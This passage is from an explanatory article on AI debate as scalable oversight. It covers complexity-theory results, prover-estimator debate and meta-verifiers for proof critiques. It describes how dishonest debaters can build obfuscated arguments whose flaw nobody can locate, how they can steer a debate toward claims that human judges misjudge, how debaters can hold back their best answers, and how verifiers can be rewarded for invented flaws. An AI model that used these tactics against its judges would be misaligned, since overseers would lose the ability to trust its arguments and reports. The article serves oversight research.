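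1. Both models see a question, and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to the limit.
3. The judge reads the exchange and decides which model said the most useful true thing.
4. Training rewards the winner at the loser's expense.

The models may give the same answer, so the game doesn't force either of them to lie.

Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. One model, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have thought Bali clearly better after Bob's first statement and impossible after Alice's objection. A judge may therefore feel sure and be wrong, and the debate goes on until one side has nothing left to say that could change the verdict.

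The debate never covers Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. If Alice drops the passport objection and proposes Hawaii instead, she loses, because Bali was enough to beat Alaska. This rule keeps the debate short by limiting it to one point at a time, since most long arguments are long because they cover many separate points.

### Every critique needs a reply

The rule behind the game is that an answer stands if every critique has a reply that the judge accepts. Let $x_0$ be the answer, $x_1$ a critique and $x_2$ a reply, and let $J = 1$ mean that the judge, looking at the final position, decides for the answer. Then $x_0$ stands if

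$$\forall x_1\, \exists x_2\;\; J(x_0, x_1, x_2) = 1.$$

If the judge can't yet decide at that point, the critic can attack the reply and the defender can answer again:

$$\forall x_1\, \exists x_2\, \forall x_3\, \exists x_4\;\; J(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = 1.$$

Each further statement adds one alternating quantifier, "for every" when the critic speaks and "there exists" when the defender does. The judge still evaluates only the last position.

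The dispute about the "/safedir" function contained only the objections somebody happened to raise, so a bad answer could have survived because nobody thought of the right objection. "For every critique" covers all the objections anyone could raise. No judge can go through them all, so debate relies on a critic that tries to find the most damaging one.

To see how much work this saves, suppose the critic and the defender take turns making yes/no choices, ten each, and a rule book lists the winner for each of the $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible sequences of choices. Checking a claim that the defender can always win could mean looking up a large share of those sequences. In a debate, the two sides make 20 choices and the judge looks up only the sequence they produced.

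One outcome can be enough because of what happens when the claim is false. With $c_i$ for the critic's choices, $d_i$ for the defender's and $W$ for "the defender wins", denying the claim reverses every quantifier:

$$\neg\,(\forall c_1 \exists d_1 \cdots \forall c_{10} \exists d_{10}\; W) \iff \exists c_1 \forall d_1 \cdots \exists c_{10} \forall d_{10}\; \neg W.$$

So if the claim is false, the critic has a first choice that keeps it false whatever the defender replies. After each reply, the critic has another such choice. By the end, the claim depends only on a single entry in the rule book, which gives the win to the critic. If the claim is true, the defender can keep it true in the same way.

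In the "/safedir" dispute, the critic wins by opening with the path "/safedir_backup/passwords.txt", because the judge can run the function on it and no reply can change the result.

But the last position proves little on its own. A careless critic can lose a game it should have won and let a false claim survive. The judge infers that the claim is true because a critic this strong would have won if it were false. Irving and colleagues compare this to an amateur watching two professionals play Go. The amateur can't evaluate the moves but can count the score, and the winner is probably the better player.

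### What each extra round allows

Irving and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory needed to solve them, to work out how far debate could extend the range of questions a judge can decide. They replace the human judge with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$. Polynomial time is the usual stand-in for "a reasonable amount of time" because an algorithm whose steps double with each extra symbol soon becomes too slow to use.

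$H$ can solve problems in the class P without help. If a model proposes a solution and $H$ only has to check it, the class is NP. Checking a completed sudoku is an example, and so is ordinary RLHF. Each additional statement in the debate lets $H$ judge problems one level higher in the polynomial hierarchy.

Planning ambulance cover for a city shows what the levels mean. The number of ambulances and road closures can grow with the city.

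| Statements | Question | Form | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does this placement reach every street in ten minutes? | $H(q)$ | P |
| 1 | Is there a placement that does? | $\exists x\, H$ | NP |
| 2 | Is there one that still does after any allowed set of road closures? | $\exists x\, \forall y\, H$ | $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ |
| 3 | What if the dispatcher can then move some ambulances? | $\exists x\, \forall y\, \exists z\, H$ | $\Sigma_3\mathrm{P}$ |
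| polynomially many | What if closures and moves keep alternating? | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1 \cdots H$ | PSPACE |

In every row, the models do the searching, and the judge only has to measure the routes on one map with the ambulances and closures marked.

Saunders and colleagues place critiques in the same hierarchy. Finding an answer that survives every critique is a typical second-level problem, and critiques of critiques belong to the third level. In this scheme, debate and recursive reward modeling reach the same level in the same number of steps.

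PSPACE, in the bottom row, contains every problem that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues' main theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge under which a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer if both sides play perfectly. The proof takes only a few lines because every PSPACE problem was already known to have an equivalent in the form shown in the bottom row.

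One of their examples is counting prime numbers. There are 82,025 primes up to 1,048,576, but Alice claims there are 82,026. She must then say how many are in each half of the range, and the two figures must add up to her total, so at least one of them is wrong. If she gives the correct 43,390 for the lower half, that leaves 38,636 for the upper half, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half, and Alice splits it again. After 20 halvings, a single number is left, and Alice's claim about it is false. The judge only has to check the addition at each step and whether that last number is prime.

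Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE. The claim that each round adds power also assumes that the levels of the hierarchy differ, which most computer scientists believe but the theorem doesn't prove. The theorem does show that a judge's limited time need not limit which questions a debate can settle, though the players may have limits of their own.

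### When the honest side would need too long

To point to the right half, Bob has to know how many primes it contains. Counting them is easy up to a million. For a range up to $10^{300}$, the debate needs only about 1,000 halvings, which a patient judge with a computer could follow. But the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for an exact count would take Bob something like $10^{150}$ steps, so he could be honest and still not know where Alice's error is.

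In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) tried to remove this weakness. They wanted the honest side to win with little more work than solving the problem takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" means that the debaters need only a reasonable amount of time and the judge needs far less.

Their solution is to limit debate to questions that a step-by-step procedure can settle, where a person with enough patience could check every step. Reviewing a long contract is an example. The simplest protocol works like this:

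1. The defender carries out the whole procedure and writes down every step. Where a step calls for human judgment, the defender predicts what a person would say.
2. The critic either accepts the result or names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step against the earlier entries it depends on. If the step is right, the defender wins, and otherwise the critic does.

Suppose a contract review takes 10,000 steps and reaches the wrong conclusion. Then at least one step doesn't follow from the steps it uses, because the procedure would have reached the right conclusion if every step were right. The critic can find the wrong step by carrying out the procedure too. If there is no wrong step, any step the critic names will pass the judge's check.

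The theorem covers any such procedure with $T$ steps. Each honest debater does work on the order of $T \log T$. The judge's time grows with $\log T$ and with the length of the question put to a person, but the number of human judgments doesn't depend on $T$. So doubling the length of the contract roughly doubles the debaters' work but doesn't require more human judgments.

A judge who reads one step out of 10,000 needs some assurance that the defender hasn't changed the other steps to fit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore allow cross-examination, which lets the critic and the judge question separate copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. If the copies contradict each other, the judge can see that the debater has changed its argument. With a language model, this only requires asking again with the earlier messages removed.

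Another version of debate handles questions on which human judges disagree. In one example, a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. The defender predicts that three quarters of human raters would say a certain study has such a flaw. If the critic disputes this, raters judge the study, and the defender wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to three quarters.

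Here the number of human judgments grows with $K^2$ but not with $T$, where $K$ limits how far the probability of the final result can move when the probabilities of individual judgments shift. With $K = 1$, shifting them all by up to one percentage point moves the result's probability by at most about one point.

A constant number of judgments can still be large. For $K = 1$, the judge in the published protocol has to detect a discrepancy of 1 in 600 in the share of raters, which by the sample-size formula takes about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. A smaller sample might suffice, since proofs like this are rarely designed to find the minimum, but measuring a share that precisely takes a large sample in any case. If the result depends on every step, $K$ can be as large as $T$, and the debate then takes more human work than having people carry out the procedure themselves.

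Doubly-efficient debate also covers fewer problems than the original. It can't settle the exact count of primes up to $10^{300}$, for example, because no one could write out the steps. The debaters have to predict human judgments very accurately, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge answers some questions wrongly.

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) return to debaters with unlimited computing power and ask how little the judge could read. They treat the procedure as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations. One debater writes down the output of every operation, and the other names one that is wrong. With 1,048,576 operations, naming one takes 20 bits, and the judge reads three more to check it. The paper gives a figure of around 20 bits for a million-bit input regardless of the problem's complexity,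 which is somewhat optimistic because a circuit with a million times as many operations would require 43. Still, the number grows very slowly. They also prove that if the answer depends on every bit of the input, the judge must read at least about as many bits as it takes to number the input's bits, so no other rules could do much better.

### Evidence that has to be added up

Some conclusions rest on many pieces of weak evidence, while a debate examines only one line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that one side could summarise the evidence and let the other challenge any part of it. Whether this works depends on how much one mistake in the summary matters.

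Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, give an example in which a claim is true if most published papers on the subject support it. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of them do, but in fact no more than half do. Then Alice has misdescribed at least one sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those said to be supportive:

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac14.$$

If Bob picks one of those papers at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a false statement. Ten independent picks would expose one about 94% of the time.

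If Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could reverse the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Li and colleagues' protocol therefore lets Bob win by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors. This seems sensible when every item calls for human judgment, because a conclusion that one doubtful paper could overturn isn't worth much. However, Alice can lose with a true claim if the only available argument for it is fragile.

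Each paper may need its own debate, and those debates may lead to others. With five levels like the one in the first example, Bob's chance of reaching a false statement in a single debate may be as low as 1 in $4^5 = 1{,}024$, so the judge would need to hold thousands of debates. That is still far less work than checking everything, which would mean looking at about 9.5 billion items if every level had 99 papers.

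### What the theorems assume

All these results assume that the judge can decide the last claim correctly. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in which Alice says the first mistake is Lemma 23.8 on page 1729. The debate narrows to one inference about "free functors" and "left adjoints". A judge who has never heard of either might still see that the conclusion follows from the premises. But Irving and colleagues ask whether people are good at checking sentences full of words they don't understand, and whether they would reject a conclusion they already believe.

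A judge who is usually right may not be good enough. Take the game with 20 choices again, and suppose the honest side has just one strategy that wins against every reply. The dishonest side still makes ten of the choices, so it can steer the game to any of 1,024 outcomes. The honest side deserves to win all of them. But if the judge misjudges 1% of outcomes at random, the chance of at least one mistake among them is

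$$1 - 0.99^{1024} \approx 0.99997.$$

A dishonest player that knows the judge well will steer the debate toward positions the judge gets wrong. So accuracy on randomly chosen positions can greatly overstate how reliable a judge would be in a debate. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, though that won't correct mistakes the judges share.

The theorems also assume strong play. If the honest side must find ten good replies, loses if it misses any one, and finds each with 95% probability, it gets through the debate only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$).

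Two copies of the same model are equally capable, but both may be bad at finding flaws, and training could make them worse. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both models learn to be honest and, with no lies to expose, forget how to expose them. The first model to start lying again would then win.

The incentives also have to be zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is always the other's loss. The judge can't tell directly who is honest, so a rule that rewarded both models for honesty would let both win by sounding honest, and they might agree on the same false story.

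Even with the right incentives, debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They consider this an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, are particularly concerned by the assumption that one of the models is truthful. Li and colleagues' protocol offers some reassurance, because within its rules honesty is each side's best strategy whatever the other does. But this result assumes perfect judges and players that follow the reward, so it can't guarantee that training will produce honest models.

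### A critique with and without an opponent

When a contractor rates a single critique from CriticGPT, nobody is rewarded for showing that it is wrong. If the contractor accepts the false claim that a link to "/etc" gets past the check, RLHF rewards the critic for a flaw it made up. In a debate, the defender would be rewarded for refuting the claim, for example with a test that the judge can run.

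Debate also affects which flaws critics leave out. A critic that aims only to be persuasive can stop at a harmless quibble, but one that wins only by defeating the answer has a reason to look for the worst flaw. If that critic reports no flaw, the judge still can't be sure that the answer is right, but the report is stronger evidence than it would be from a critic with nothing at stake.

Irving and colleagues use an example to show how much a judge can infer when an opponent doesn't refute a claim. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a photo of a cat or a dog, and a judge who can't see it has to decide which it is. Each debater may reveal only one pixel per game. If Alice says that a certain pixel is green and Bob knows that it isn't, Bob can reveal it and win. If he doesn't, the judge can believe Alice without seeing the pixel, whereas her claim would be weak evidence if Bob weren't there to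 challenge it.

A judge could instead check a few steps at random, without any opponent. Chen and colleagues show that this can work with one model and a judge if the conclusion would still hold despite a small share of wrong judgments. But if a single wrong step out of 10,000 is enough to invalidate the conclusion, a judge who checks 100 steps at random has only a 1% chance of finding it, while a critic that knows where the error is can point it out.

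Researchers test whether an opponent helps the judge by comparing debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports that human judges did better with debate in a reading task, though results on other tasks have been less encouraging. When asked whether training models to win would also teach them to manipulate people, the speaker replied that we have to rely on the other debater to point out the manipulation. That debater has to locate the fault, and a dishonest model can sometimes construct an argument so long that its opponent can tell there is a mistake but can't find the faulty step.

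## Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

An obfuscated argument is a false argument with so many steps that not even a capable opponent can say which step fails. It is the strongest objection to the idea that checkable steps end the regress, because a judge may be able to check any step and still not know which one to check.

### How the problem came up

Researchers at OpenAI encountered obfuscated arguments in 2019, when they tested debate with people in place of models. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates about puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* in *Writeup*. One puzzle is whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts (it doesn't). One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. The researchers wanted judges who didn't know the physics to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes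 of reading.

At first the dishonest debaters won by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them or changing the subject. The researchers then made both sides state a few explicit claims and continue the debate on a single disputed point. They also added rules against ambiguous wording.

One tactic still worked under all of these rules. The dishonest debater would build a large argument that was mostly true, and the honest debater, who understood the physics and knew the answer, couldn't find the mistake. The rules let an argument stand if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it, so the wrong answer won. Barnes and Christiano (2020) report in *Debate update* that they could construct such arguments for every physics question they were studying.

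### How to build one

The arguer doesn't need to know where the flaw is. In a method Barnes and Christiano describe, the arguer picks a related claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. They argue that this claim supports their answer, then defend the claim in the same way. After many rounds, the arguer is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

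Their example from formal logic shows how well this hides the flaw. Suppose $F$ is false, and $A$ is some statement that neither debater can settle. The dishonest debater defends $F$ with two claims:

$$A \qquad\text{and}\qquad A \Rightarrow F.$$

If $A$ is false, the first claim is wrong. If $A$ is true, the second is. The honest debater knows that exactly one of them is wrong but can't tell which. The dishonest debater then picks another unsettled statement, $B$, and defends $A$ with

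$$B \Rightarrow A \qquad\text{and}\qquad (B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A.$$

If $A$ is true, both of these are true. If $A$ is false, the first fails when $B$ is true and the second fails when $B$ is false. The claim $A \Rightarrow F$ splits in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims. Exactly one is false, and as far as either debater knows, it could be any of them.

The honest debater can be sure that $F$ is false without finding the flaw in the argument for it. For example, a fast test can show that a large number isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater who says the number is prime can divide the possible factors into ranges and claim, for each range, that it doesn't contain a factor. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which.

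Barnes and Christiano don't expect this example to fool a judge. The honest debater could explain that checking the proof behind the test is much easier than factoring, so if nobody finds a mistake in that proof, that is some evidence it is correct. The physics arguments had no such clue. An experienced physicist might sense that an approach was suspiciously messy, but that is hard to prove to a layperson.

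### A thousand plausible steps

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong. A judge who checks one step at random has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the mistake. To have a 95% chance, the judge must check 950 different steps, which saves little work over checking them all.

Now suppose nobody knows whether there is a mistake, and each step is independently 99.9% likely to be true. The probability that they all hold is

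$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

A sensible judge would accept any of these steps if asked about it alone, yet the argument as a whole probably fails.

An obfuscated argument is even worse. If exactly one of the 1,000 steps is false and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step is 99.9% likely to be true, but the probability that they all hold is zero. If the steps are instead either all true or all false, that probability is 99.9%. So even with perfectly accurate probabilities for the individual steps, a judge can infer almost nothing about the conclusion without knowing how the steps depend on each other.

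In a debate, an honest argument and an obfuscated one look nearly the same. In both cases, one side says the argument is sound, and the other says it must contain a mistake but can't point to it. Every step the judge checks is right in an honest argument, and almost every step is right in an obfuscated one. In two partly worked-out honest arguments from the physics debates, the largest gap between the two sides' probabilities for a final claim was about 100% against 96%. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

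### Repairs that fail or cost too much

Requiring the critic to name the weakest step doesn't help in the logic example, because all 1,024 claims are equally doubtful and the critic can only guess. The defender doesn't know where the mistake is either, so asking the defender doesn't help.

Cross-examination works well against a different trick, which is changing what a term means partway through the debate. In the dispute about the "/safedir" function, the defender said that the check uses the file's "real location". If the critic brings up symbolic links, the defender could reply that "real location" only meant the path without any "..". To prevent this, the critic can ask a copy of the defender, saved right after that statement, whether "real location" means the location after following links. The copy has no access to the rest of the debate, so it can't fit its answer to what came later.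 People can't be copied, so the researchers suggested that a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

Cross-examination forces a dishonest debater to settle the details of an argument in advance, which can expose a flaw the debater is hiding. But a debater with an obfuscated argument doesn't know where the flaw is, so they can settle every detail and answer every question consistently.

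*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea of saved copies. Its verifier repeatedly resets a single model to an earlier state and asks it about different parts of its work, so the model's answers can't depend on earlier questions. The method needs no honest opponent. In a test with computations that used up to 67 million judgments by an image classifier, the verifier had to consult the classifier only about 76 times.

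As with the single-model method of Chen and colleagues, though, the result must still hold when a small share of the judgments are wrong. The verifier needs more judgments as that share shrinks. If one wrong step in 1,000 can invalidate the conclusion, the allowable share is below 1 in 1,000 and the saving disappears.

Barnes and Christiano's fallback is for both debaters to write out their entire arguments and for a model trained to imitate a human judge to check every step. This works if the arguments are short enough to write out. But an expert's reasoning may be short only because it relies on concepts that a layperson lacks. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version a person can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the version an AI can judge is quite short.

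The judge could also reject every long argument in which each step matters. That would block every obfuscated argument, but also many true ones. One honest argument about floating icebergs already had more than 20 parts when only one branch had reached a claim the judge could settle. Critique-Resilient Benchmarking's milder rule lets a critic reject an obscure answer by pointing to a specific gap, but an obfuscated argument might have no visible gap.

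Formal proofs largely avoid the problem because a computer can check every step, so nobody has to guess which one to look at. Obfuscation is a threat when the steps need human judgment and there are too many for people to check.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) offers the most developed response. In its protocol, the critic only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, without having to find the flaw. The paper therefore calls the critic the estimator, and the other debater is the prover.

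1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims whose answers are supposed to settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on each other.
4. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right.
5. The prover splits that subclaim in turn, and the debate continues until it reaches a claim that a person can judge.

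In the last round, the prover gains an amount equal to the estimator's error if the human verdict shows that the error was in the direction the prover named, and loses that amount if it was in the other direction. In earlier rounds, the estimator's new probabilities replace the human verdict, so an estimator that contradicts itself loses too. The prover also earns a small reward at the start if its answer matches the estimator's opinion.

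Suppose a dishonest prover says that a program is secure and splits this into ten subclaims, one for each part of the program. Both sides know that one part has a hole, but neither knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim 90% and still say that there is no chance of all ten being true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once:

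$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Claiming that 90% is too high also earns zero on average. The prover therefore gains nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't locate, and the estimator didn't have to locate the flaw either.

If the program is secure and the estimator gives the same numbers, the prover can challenge any of the ten probabilities as too low and gain 0.1 every time. But 0.1 is a small penalty for an estimator that labeled a secure program insecure, and with 1,000 subclaims the penalty would be only 0.001. The protocol compensates by raising the stakes with each level, by an amount that depends on how easily small errors in the subclaims can overturn the main claim.

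### The theorem and its stability assumption

Let $z$ be the list of correct answers to the subclaims and $M(z)$ the answer they imply for the main claim. Let $z'$ be a list with random errors. The split is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$,

$$P(z'_i \neq z_i) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for each } i \quad\Longrightarrow\quad P\big(M(z') \neq M(z)\big) \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

If each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the main claim has at most a $\rho$% chance of being wrong. The stakes rise by a factor of $\rho$ at each level.

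The theorem has two halves. Let $d$ be the number of levels.

- **Honest provers do well.** If the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its splits are $\rho$-stable, it can expect a reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever the estimator does.
- **Dishonest provers do worse.** For every prover there is an estimator that holds its average reward to at most $p/\rho^{d+1} + \eta$, where $p$ is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and $\eta$ is a margin of error.

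The first half may fail on a small share of questions. The second half doesn't need the stability assumption, so a prover gains nothing from dishonesty even when its argument is unstable. Together they imply that if stable arguments exist, a prover does best by answering almost every question correctly. The original version defined stability incorrectly, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined the paper found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version has the corrected proof.

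The estimator needs only modestly more computing power than the prover by the standards of complexity theory, but the bound on its size can still be enormous. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, the honest prover's guaranteed reward is $1/4{,}096$, and $\eta$ has to be smaller than that for the theorem to separate honest provers from dishonest ones. The bound grows with $1/\eta^2$, which contributes a factor of more than 16 million. It also grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per split, which contributes a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

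The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to find the estimator, because each step of its construction uses the true answers, which nobody has. Developers would have to hope that training finds an estimator about as good.

### Which arguments the assumption excludes

A claim that most studies support a drug has $\rho = 4$ if two thirds of them do, however many studies there are. But if an argument needs every step to be true, one false step is enough to overturn the conclusion. If the false step is equally likely to be any of 1,000 steps, each step has only a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so $\rho$ is 1,000.

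Splitting the argument more gradually doesn't help. Halving a 1,024-step argument ten times gives only two parts per split, so $\rho = 2$. But Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates before it gets a useful signal. Here that is $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ debates, which is no better than having the judge check every step.

This excludes ordinary mathematical proofs, and many arguments that a contract or a program has no flaw. Barnes, commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the protocol, *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), praises the technical work but doesn't think it solves the original examples. It was always possible to keep out obfuscated arguments by rejecting anything that might be one, but the hard part was accepting the honest arguments that look the same. Irving agrees that the result shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether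 obfuscation is a problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues reply that people should distrust an argument that depends on many imprecise judgments all being right. That is reasonable for a review of the evidence on a drug, and a prover who knows the truth may be able to find a sturdier argument for it. For example, a programmer can supply many tests, so that the case for the code doesn't depend on any one of them. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that a stable argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims that people judge directly. But the judge has to know that the evidence is independent, because ten newspaper reports based on one press release are a single piece of evidence.

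Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove the mathematical subclaims in Lean and leave only the less exact ones to the estimator. This looks like the best division of labour so far, but many fragile arguments can't be formalised. A legal case, for instance, may depend on a dozen findings about what people intended.

Li and colleagues improve the protocol for stable arguments. Their critic picks subclaims at random, with probabilities based on how much the conclusion depends on each one, so it doesn't have to identify which answers are wrong or even likely to be wrong. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average. They also prove that a protocol that can learn about human judgment only by asking for judgments needs on the order of $\rho^d$ of them to check a given argument reliably. For the argument with 1,024 steps, that again means about a thousand judgments.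 Better debate rules can't lower this number without a further assumption about how people judge.

### Tests and open problems

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on prover-estimator debate using questions about long texts, but the training didn't work. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover barely changed. In a sample debate from a larger model, the estimator gave probabilities near 50%, and the prover chose subclaims that had little to do with the claim they were meant to support.

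Guan and Hou attribute the result to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what training can teach. They don't consider the result a refutation, because their models had only 1 to 8 billion parameters and the debates were too shallow for obfuscation to arise. If a prover can't split a question sensibly, the experiment can't show much about what a capable prover would learn.

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) is more encouraging about debate in general. When the researchers trained a single model on mathematics with rewards from an AI judge, its rewards kept rising while its accuracy peaked early and then fell. Debate training reduced this problem. If the debaters had learned to win with obfuscated arguments, we would expect them to have high rewards and poor accuracy too. But the experiment wasn't designed to provoke such arguments, so it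 is only weak evidence that they are rare.

Irving, who worked on the protocol at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), thinks most experiments since 2020 have been too small to detect obfuscation. Barnes wants experiments with well-trained judges and a demanding standard, such as whether debate gives the right answer very reliably, rather than whether it beats a baseline by a significant margin. Barnes also thinks the problem could be manageable if obfuscated arguments are hard to construct for most questions, or if a future protocol can show whether the debaters would have noticed a flaw if there were one.

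The guarantee also depends on the estimator knowing what the prover knows. In the example of the insecure program, neither side knew which part had the security hole. If the prover had put it there on purpose, it could pick a subclaim it knew to be true, say that 90% was too low, and gain every time. Irving proposes using the same model, or a similar one, for both roles and letting the estimator see the prover's context or reasoning. A much stronger prover could still defeat the estimator.

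The protocol also doesn't correct mistakes that human judges make consistently. Another commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary imagines judges who always find negatively worded claims improbable. The prover writes the subclaims and picks which one to pursue, so it can steer the debate to a claim that people will misjudge. The estimator then loses if it gives the true probability. If it predicts the human mistake instead, its probabilities may contradict each other. Irving calls this a big issue. The UK AISI includes it in a list of open problems for outside researchers and asks whether the estimator could block questions that exploit such biases. The list also includes the problem of debaters that hold back their best answers so that training can't reinforce them.

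*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines how developers might use debate in an overall argument that a superhuman AI system is safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see their protocol as a contribution to such an argument, but say that many other gaps in the outline remain.

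## Models trained to check critiques

In a debate, an opponent has to expose a false critique. Developers can also train a separate model to do this by having experts rate critiques and training it to predict their ratings. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) call such a model a meta-verifier in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. The meta-verifier checks whether the flaws named in a critique exist and justify the critique's verdict. They used one to train DeepSeekMath-V2, a system from the Chinese company DeepSeek that writes mathematical proofs.

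Until then, developers had mostly trained models in mathematics by rewarding correct final answers, which a program can check. But a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and many proofs have no final answer to check. To train a model to write proofs, developers need some way to judge the reasoning.

### Full marks for an invented flaw

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 contest problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof scored 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omitted details scored 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error scored 0. The researchers then trained another model, the verifier, to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. The verifier's reward was

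$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(1 - |s' - s|\big),$$

where $s$ is the expert's score and $s'$ the verifier's. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

The flaws on the list don't affect this reward. Suppose developers used the same scheme for code, and an expert gave the original "/safedir" function a score of 0. A verifier could also give it 0 and claim that users can escape from the folder with "..". That claim is false because `abspath` removes "..", but the verifier would earn the full reward, just as if it had pointed out the problem with "/safedir_backup".

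Models sometimes reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons, as Kong and colleagues found with proofs, and some training methods don't screen for this. In *Critique to Verify*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) show a model the correct solution, have it write critiques, and keep those whose final verdict matches the known answer. Seeing the solution should help, but they don't check whether the flaws named in the critiques are real.

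### Adding critique quality to the reward

To close the loophole, Shao and colleagues had experts score the verifier's critiques too. A critique scores 0 if every flaw it names is false and 0.5 if only some are. If all the flaws are real, or it names none, it scores 1, unless it misdescribes something or its verdict doesn't fit the flaws it lists, in which case it scores 0.5. The meta-verifier learned to predict these scores, and its rating became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

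$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}.$$

Here $R_{\text{score}}$ is the earlier term $1 - |s' - s|$. The table shows what changes, assuming the layout is right and the meta-verifier makes no mistakes.

| Expert's score for the proof | What the verifier does | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | names a real fatal flaw, gives 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | names a real fatal flaw and an invented one, gives 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
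| 0 | names only invented flaws, gives 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | reports no flaw, gives 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | names only invented flaws, gives 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | reports no flaw, gives 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If a proof has a small flaw that the verifier can't find, the old reward favoured inventing a different flaw, while the new reward favours reporting nothing.

On proofs set aside for testing, the average quality score of the verifier's critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its accuracy in predicting scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier produced both quality scores, and training had rewarded the verifier for critiques that the meta-verifier rated highly. Some of the rise could therefore come from false claims that the meta-verifier tends to accept. New expert ratings of the critiques would be a better test.

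Kong and colleagues provide some independent evidence. They trained a smaller verifier with a similar reward, except that their meta-verifier could consult an expert's notes on each proof. They then tested the verifier on 94 proofs it had not trained on, comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts instead of using the meta-verifier to grade it. A verifier rewarded only for its verdicts rejected 67.3% of the invalid proofs, and one also rewarded for its explanations rejected 72.1%, a difference of only a few proofs. Both accepted about the same share of valid proofs.

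DeepSeek then used its verifier to supply the reward for training the prover, the model that writes proofs. Shao and colleagues found that a prover asked to assess its own proof tended to call it correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made the prover critique each of its proofs, and weighted the proof's score at 0.76 and the self-critique's at 0.24. A prover that writes a worthless proof receives a reward of 0.24 if it accurately explains what is wrong, and zero if it calls the proof correct.

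### Labels without human raters

As the prover improves, its mistakes become harder to spot and experts need longer to score each proof. Shao and colleagues therefore automated the scoring:

1. The verifier writes $n$ independent critiques of a proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports a flaw $m$ times. The critique counts as valid if most of the checks uphold it.
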